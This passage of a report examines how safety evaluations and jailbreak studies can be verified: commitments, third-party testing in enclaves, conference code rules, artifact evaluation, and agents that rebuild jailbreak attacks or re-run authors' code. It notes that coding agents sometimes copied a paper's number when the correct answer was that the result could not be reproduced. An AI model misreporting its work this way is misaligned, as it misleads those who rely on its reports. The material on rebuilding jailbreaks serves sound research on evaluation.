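prompt = "full text of fraud-017"
salt = secrets.token_bytes(32)
commitment = hashlib.sha256(salt + prompt.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The salt is a random value that stops anyone from finding the prompt by hashing likely guesses. The researchers publish the 200 commitments on 1 May and keep the prompts and salts private. In September they release fraud-017 with its salt. A reader runs the last line again and compares the result with the commitment published in May.

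A match shows that the researchers had fixed this prompt by the time they published the commitment. It does not show that:

- the prompt is harmful or well chosen
- the researchers actually tested the models on it
- the 200 prompts include every one they tried
- the commitment dates from 1 May, unless someone independent recorded it

Anthropic uses commitments for software flaws its models find. Its public ledger lists a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report, so readers can later compare the published details with the ledger. A company can also commit to a model's weights during an audit. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), this can help customers confirm that the company hasn't switched models afterwards.

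Commitments also make it possible to inspect part of a secret test set fairly. If the owners chose which prompts to reveal, they could pick the best ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a procedure that takes this choice away from them:

1. The owner commits to every item and registers the list with several independent servers.
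2. A public network, which neither the owner nor the auditors control, produces a random number after registration.
3. A fixed formula uses that number to select the items.
4. The owner reveals those items and their salts, and anyone can verify the selection. A missing item counts as a failure.

If $k$ of the $n$ items are bad and the owner reveals $m$, the probability that the sample contains at least one bad item is

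$$P = 1 - \binom{n-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}$$

If ten of 200 prompts are bad, revealing 20 at random has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is bad, the chance is 10%, so the method is better at detecting a generally poor test set than an isolated mistake.

A dishonest owner could register the same prompts five times with different salts and show only the most favorable sample, raising the chance of hiding all ten bad prompts from 34% to about 87%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the owner and auditors agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. This requires at least one honest server. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a related blockchain system for benchmark scores.

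### Letting someone else run the test

A third party can hold the secret data and run the test for everyone. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that does this, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data owners submit an unpublished dataset and a task, model owners submit models, and NIST publishes each eligible model's scores with a measure of uncertainty.

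The programme doesn't yet cover safety. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on reviewing variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. Participation is voluntary, and at launch the programme had results for only one example model. NIST's *FAQs* say the agency will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. They also warn that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others.

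NIST posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them. This rule would be valuable in a safety test because it prevents a company from submitting many versions in private and publishing only the best. One developer did that with 27 versions on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

A third party still has to be trusted with both the data and the model, and few developers will hand over the weights of a leading model. If the tester instead sends prompts to the developer's own service, the developer can read them. Trask and colleagues tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts data in memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private AILuminate prompts in five steps:

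1. The model's owner provides a mock version, so that the evaluator can write compatible code.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of the software it is running.
3. Each side checks the record against the software it expects.
4. Both sides approve the code and send in the encrypted model and prompts.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

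Each side still has to trust the published software, the processor's maker and some of the maker's closed code. Trask and colleagues also assume that the maker and the cloud provider won't conspire. In this trial, Google, where many of the paper's authors work, supplied both the model and the cloud. The owners of the prompts therefore relied mainly on the processor's maker and the software to keep the prompts from Google.

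If an enclave releases only summary scores, outsiders also can't re-score the responses or re-analyse the results. Before the test, the two sides could agree to export one verdict per prompt, without the prompt's text. They could also keep the encrypted responses for a later audit, so that the judge's mistakes could still be corrected after the enclave shuts down.

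## Submission rules and how packages are checked

The paper on the invented defence could appear at a leading conference even if its researchers had shown nobody the verdict file. Some venues require code and data, while others only encourage authors to share them. Even venues with strict rules may not assign anyone to run the files.

### Two sets of rules at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a main track for new methods and an Evaluations and Datasets track for work on testing. The invented paper proposes a defence, so it would belong in the main track.

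In the handbook for that track, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency and ethics. Under its checklist guidelines, the organisers reject papers without one before review (a desk rejection). But NeurIPS tells reviewers in the handbook that answering "no" to some questions is "typically not grounds for rejection", so authors can admit that they are withholding their code and still comply. They may attach code and data in a file of up to 100 megabytes, enough for all 8,000 responses in the invented study, but reviewers don't have to open it.

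The rules would be stricter if the same researchers presented their base prompts and grading script as a new benchmark. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers for the evaluations track requires code when the main contribution is a reusable tool "whose functionality must be inspected in order to evaluate the scientific claims".

| | Main track | Evaluations and Datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| Code at submission | Optional | Mandatory for reusable tools; authors of other papers must explain why they left it out |
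| New datasets at submission | Optional, with advice on storage | Mandatory, with a machine-readable description |
| Who looks | Reviewers, if they choose to | Software checks the dataset's links and description; reviewers check the rest |
| Likely penalty | Desk rejection for a missing checklist | Desk rejection for data or required code that reviewers can't reach |
| After acceptance | NeurIPS strongly encourages release | Code and data must be public by the deadline for the final version |

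The 2026 documents differ on whether a benchmark must come with code. The call for papers lists benchmark suites among the tools that need it. The reviewing guidelines from NeurIPS (2026) only "strongly" encourage code for a benchmark and let reviewers accept a good explanation for its absence. Under the same guidelines, evaluation software without code is rejected unless the authors have a convincing reason. A jailbreak benchmark without code could therefore pass or fail depending on which document the reviewer follows.

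The automated check covers only the dataset's description. It finds dead links and missing fields, but it can't determine whether a prompt labelled harmful is harmful or whether two splits contain requests from the same family. Reviewers have to judge both. In 2026 they had four weeks for their assigned papers and were not allowed to use language models.

Test environments for agents also face looser storage rules than datasets. The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines exempt executable environments from the rules on where to store data, and authors can put code on any platform. This exemption from long-term storage is a weakness because container images and tool code are among the parts of a package most likely to stop working.

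### Exemptions for secret and sensitive data

Authors can keep part of a test set private to avoid contamination, but NeurIPS (2026) says in its FAQ that the public part must be the paper's main contribution. They can also give reviewers a private link and wait until acceptance to release the dataset publicly. A paper can lose its place in the proceedings if its dataset never becomes public.

Permanent restrictions are harder to justify. NeurIPS allows gated access only if it serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records. The access procedure must also be open to a large section of the public, provide quick responses and last for many years. Safety data can qualify, since the reviewing guidelines treat a child-safety test set without proper access controls as a possible ethics problem. But a scheme like FAR.AI's, which limits access to governments, developers and established researchers,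 might not be open enough.

This exemption covers only datasets, so researchers who wanted to withhold the code for a dangerous attack tool would have to persuade reviewers that they had a good reason. They could draw some support from the handbook's guidance that researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The handbook doesn't cover cases where that procedure forbids publication, as some developers' reporting programmes do.

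### Rules at other venues

Several other machine learning conferences have rules similar to those of the NeurIPS main track. IJCAI, a general AI conference, has asked reviewers to rate how reproducible a paper's results are, but it accepts papers without code if reviewers believe the results are reproducible in principle. AISTATS, which covers AI and statistics, expects papers to include a reproducibility checklist, but links to code and data are optional. ICML has adopted guidelines similar to the NeurIPS checklist, according to Keita and Homan.

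A paper that looks reproducible may still lack necessary details. Keita and Homan cite a survey of 400 papers from the AI conferences IJCAI and AAAI, in which no paper documented every variable needed to reproduce its results, and the typical paper documented 20% to 30% of them. The five jailbreaks that agents rebuilt from text alone show how much such gaps can matter.

Computer security has gone further, and the USENIX Security conference requires authors to release their artifacts, according to Rani (2026) in *Beyond Reproducibility*. Many security conferences also run artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test the code and award badges for being available, working or giving the claimed results. Authors can usually decline evaluation without penalty. Keita and Homan add that most venues evaluate artifacts after accepting the paper, so a failure doesn't affect whether it appears.

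Researchers who re-test someone else's claim also have outlets for their work. The NeurIPS evaluations track welcomes audits and negative results, and a separate NeurIPS track presents reproducibility studies that have already passed review at the journal TMLR. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing the code but does not require it, even for these reproducibility studies.

### Public guidelines

Governments have started to publish voluntary advice for evaluators. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, while the separate AI 800-3 deals with statistical models. In July, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the January draft.

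The draft is fairly cautious about releasing files. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft describes releasing transcripts, the full records of a model's words and actions, as an emerging practice. Of the four checks, item-level results allow re-analysis and transcripts allow re-scoring.

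The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as essential for judging the safety of agents. In transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. A final accuracy score would count such an error the same as a harmless failure.

The international guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guide is for outside organisations that run existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It tells them to:

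- keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge
- record the model version, provider, code commit and settings
- note every change they tried while improving the prompts, including discarded ones
- compare the judge with human labels on a representative sample
- use separate items for exploring, tuning and final testing

All of this would help someone check a jailbreak study, but the guide explicitly excludes red-team and safeguard testing, even automated refusal tests. It also calls for evaluators to keep their logs but doesn't call for publishing them.

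The guide's suggested split would work badly for a small safety test. As a starting point, it puts 70% to 80% of the items in the tuning set and 20% to 30% in the final test. With 200 base prompts, the final test could have only 40. If the attack succeeded on eight of those, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 10% to 35%, too wide to distinguish the invented success rates of 20% and 30%. The guide does call these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The researchers would do better to collect separate prompts for tuning and keep all 200 for the final test.

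### Developers' own reports

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, reports they publish with new models. A system card doesn't go through conference review, so no reviewer can ask for the verdicts or reject the document for lacking them. In the nine documents Kaur reviewed, only one result came with the exact counts that readers need for even the easiest check.

By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, along with internal and external validity, according to the network's guide. But a developer could meet this requirement by showing the evidence to a regulator or a hired auditor, without giving the public any files.

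A system card could safely include a table of prompt identifiers, verdicts and model versions, which would let outsiders compare two releases prompt by prompt. The developer would still choose which tests to include, a problem conference papers also have.

### Does artifact evaluation help?

Olszewski and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest study of packages in this area, examining machine learning papers published between 2013 and 2022 at four leading security conferences. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that the study took more than eight person-years.

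| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with artifacts | 298 of 744 (40%) |
| Artifacts that included setup instructions | 57% |
| Artifacts that ran | 44% according to Keita and Homan, 46% according to Heye and colleagues |
| Tested code that gave the published results | 20% |

If the last figure refers to all 298 artifacts, only about 60 of the 744 papers, or 8%, had code that reproduced their results. The other results may still be correct. Code can fail when a library changes or a dataset moves, and the oldest of these papers were about ten years old when the study appeared.

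Later studies disagree about what Olszewski and colleagues found on artifact evaluation. Keita and Homan report that the study found no statistically significant improvement from introducing evaluation committees, either in whether artifacts were available or in whether they worked. Rani cites the same study as showing that artifact evaluation makes reproductions more likely to succeed.

Both accounts could be right if they rest on different comparisons. A study of the committees could compare all of a conference's papers before and after it introduced one, or compare artifacts that were evaluated with those that weren't. Suppose 44 out of 100 artifacts run in the year before a conference sets up a committee, and 44 out of 100 run in the year after. In the second year, authors volunteer 20 artifacts for evaluation, and 15 of them run. Of the other 80, 29 run.

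| Artifacts | Run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Not evaluated | 29 of 80 | 36% |
| All, after the committee | 44 of 100 | 44% |
| All, before the committee | 44 of 100 | 44% |

Evaluated artifacts could work twice as often as others even if the committee changed nothing, if authors with working code were more willing to have it tested. A study could also miss a real improvement. If few authors take part, a committee could greatly improve their code without causing a statistically significant change in the average for the whole conference. Randomly assigning willing authors to evaluation or no evaluation would separate the effect of evaluation from the effect of who volunteers.

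Evidence from software engineering is also discouraging. Heye and colleagues cite a study of 1,487 artifacts from 2017 to 2022 that found no significant improvement in overall quality. But most of this evidence concerns voluntary schemes, so it is of little use for predicting what a mandatory one would do.

Code release may have become more common. Rani obtained source code for 1,388 (61%) of 2,268 papers with artifact records from the same four security conferences between 2023 and 2025. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%, because it covers all of security rather than only machine learning, and papers with artifacts may be more likely to have such a record. If the rise is real, mandatory release could be one reason.

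Some researchers think that checking exact numbers is the wrong goal. Keita and Homan describe a 2023 panel on computer systems research that wanted evaluators to focus on whether others could reuse an artifact. That makes sense for software that people will build on, but less so for a safety claim, where a developer may decide to deploy a model because the reported number is 20% and not 30%.

### Agents that rebuild attacks

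Language-model agents could greatly reduce the work needed for the most demanding check, which is rebuilding a method from its paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, one agent planned each attack from the paper, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

Across the 30 attacks, rebuilt success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, but individual attacks had larger errors in both directions. The extra repair attempt for attacks that fell short could raise this average but not lower it, because Fang and colleagues kept a repaired version only if it did at least as well. If the repairs had raised three attacks by ten points each, they would have added one point to the average, which would have been about −0.7 without them. Even after this step, two attacks were more than ten points short, by 11.8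 and 16.0 points.

The choice of papers also limits the result. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. When a paper reported several set-ups, they reproduced the main one with the most recent GPT model. These prompt sets are well known and the models are widely available, so attacks that need unusual data, a private model or a complicated agent environment may be much harder to reproduce.

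The agents also had the published rates as a target, and these determined which attacks got another try. If the published rate was 80%, a coding error that raised the rebuilt rate to 80% would have gone unnoticed, while one that lowered it to 65% would have prompted a search for bugs. A stricter test would hide the published rates until the code was final, or give every attack the same number of repair attempts. The system is still useful because it lets researchers run 30 attacks on a new model with the same prompts and judge.

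### Agents that run the authors' code

Re-running existing code should be easier than rebuilding it, and recent coding agents do it well under good conditions. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Results correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
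| Papers with every result correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The researchers kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, except for ten deliberately impossible tasks. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle sound packages and don't show how many published packages are sound. Many of the packages were still missing libraries or had file paths that worked only on the author's computer, and Claude Code got past these problems every time.

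The impossible tasks lacked data or code, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. When the agents could also read the paper, they sometimes copied its number instead of giving that answer. Access to the paper otherwise helped, especially for Codex, which failed to produce an answer for 27.0% of papers when it could not read them and 5.6% when it could.

A conference that used such agents could give them the instructions but remove the results. The analysis section recommended including the script's expected output in the package. That output should go in a separate file, which the conference would compare with the agent's figures only after the run. The wording of the request also matters, because Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle prompts could nudge agents into searching for an analysis that matched the paper.

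Heye and colleagues built a toolkit for the volunteers who evaluate security artifacts, and tested it on papers from the study by Olszewski and colleagues. The toolkit first rates how reproducible a paper seems from its text, then tries to install and run the code, and then looks for common methodological flaws. It prepared a working environment for 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. The combined system correctly classified more than 72% of papers as reproducible or not.

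That accuracy should be compared with a baseline. About 18% of the full set of 744 papers had code that ran, so a program that called every paper irreproducible would be right about 82% of the time by that standard. The toolkit's saved error logs may be more useful to a volunteer than its overall rating. Heye and colleagues suggest that conferences could use the first step to screen out papers with low scores. That seems unwise because the scores depend mainly on how the paper and its instructions are written, so authors could raise them by having a language model write a polished guide to code that doesn't work.

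The 2026 evaluations track at NeurIPS bans all use of language models in reviewing, and the main track forbids reviewers from giving submitted code to unapproved models. Authors face no such restriction, so they can have an agent run their package on a clean machine before they submit it.

### Signed records of experiments

A successful re-run doesn't prove where the published numbers came from. An author could invent a success rate of 20%, then submit working code that gives 21%. Reviewers would probably attribute the difference to chance.

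Keita and Homan's proposed solution is nonrepudiation, a term from computer security for proof that someone can't later deny an action. Their system, K-Veritas, works roughly like this:

1. A monitoring program watches the experiment without changing it or reading the dataset.
2. It records hashes of the code, settings and output, along with the reported scores, processor activity and memory use.
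3. An independent service signs the record with a key that the author doesn't have.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record hasn't changed.

The service also logs each run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones. For the invented defence, the log could show that the researchers ran the monitored test ten times and kept one result. The log would provide much of the list of every run, but it would omit runs made outside the monitoring program.

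A signature protects the record from later changes, but an author could still run a script that prints chosen scores and sign the result. Keita and Homan argue that faking a large training run convincingly would take heavy computation, because the processor activity has to match the claim. This argument is weaker for jailbreak tests on hosted models. Most of the computing happens on the provider's servers, so a real test and a fake one could look much alike on the researcher's machine. Signed receipts from the provider for each response would be better evidence.

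It is unclear how much fraud such a system would prevent. Keita and Homan cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, and 14% said they had seen a colleague falsify data. People may be reluctant to admit fraud, so 2% is probably too low. Still, more than half of the artifacts in the study by Olszewski and colleagues didn't run, which suggests that ordinary neglect is a far more common obstacle than fraud. Conferences that can make only one reform should address neglect first.

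### Packages that are unsafe to run

Anyone who checks a package has to run a stranger's code. Rani scanned the 1,388 security artifacts with automatic tools and got 132,431 warnings of possible weaknesses. Of the warnings reviewed more closely, 44.8% were relevant to security, and the rest were false alarms or harmless in context.

The most widespread warning, found in 611 artifacts, concerned code that loads saved objects without checking where they came from. An attacker can use a malicious file to run commands on the reader's computer. Safety packages are also at risk because some formats for model weights and saved results have the same weakness.

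Many of the weaknesses matter only if someone reuses the code in a new setting, so the 44.8% doesn't mean that nearly half of the packages are dangerous. For example, a tool for identifying software versions inserted an address typed by the user directly into a system command. This was safe while the researchers typed the addresses themselves, but if someone put the tool on a public website, a visitor could add their own commands.

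Such reuse is common. Rani found that 71% of the artifacts' GitHub repositories had at least one fork, a copy another user makes to work on. Artifact evaluators don't check for these weaknesses, so a badge isn't evidence that the code is safe. Reviewers should run packages in an isolated container with no passwords or private files. Authors can scan their own code before release and store results as plain text, which can't run commands when a program only reads it.

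### What checking costs

The study by Olszewski and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. It took eight person-years, which at 1,700 working hours a year is about 18 hours for each of the 744 papers, or 46 hours for each of the 298 artifacts. Some of that time went on recording data for the study, but conference reviewers could hardly spend even half as long on every paper they receive.

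Anonymous review adds work for authors. The NeurIPS evaluations track made double-blind review the default in 2026, so authors must remove their names and institutions from the code as well as the paper. Heye and colleagues point out that anonymizing a package can also remove code or instructions that evaluators need. Authors then have to prepare a second, named version for publication.

A small academic group may be unable to pay for 8,000 responses twice, and a reviewer may not have access to the processors or hosted model an experiment needs. Requiring that every reviewer be able to re-run every result would favour cheap experiments over informative ones and exclude many tests of the most widely used models.

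Re-analysis avoids nearly all of these burdens. Submission software could run the authors' script on their verdict file and compare the output with the numbers in the paper. For the invented study, this would take seconds and catch mistakes such as a wrong denominator. Authors who can't complete the re-analysis should want to find out why before publication.

Volunteers could then spend their time on re-scoring, which requires judgement. Reading 50 responses at two minutes each would take less than two hours. They should choose the responses at random from both versions of the model and include some that the judge rejected. A full re-run makes most sense when a developer plans to rely on the defence, because that developer can pay for it and has a reason to want the right answer.
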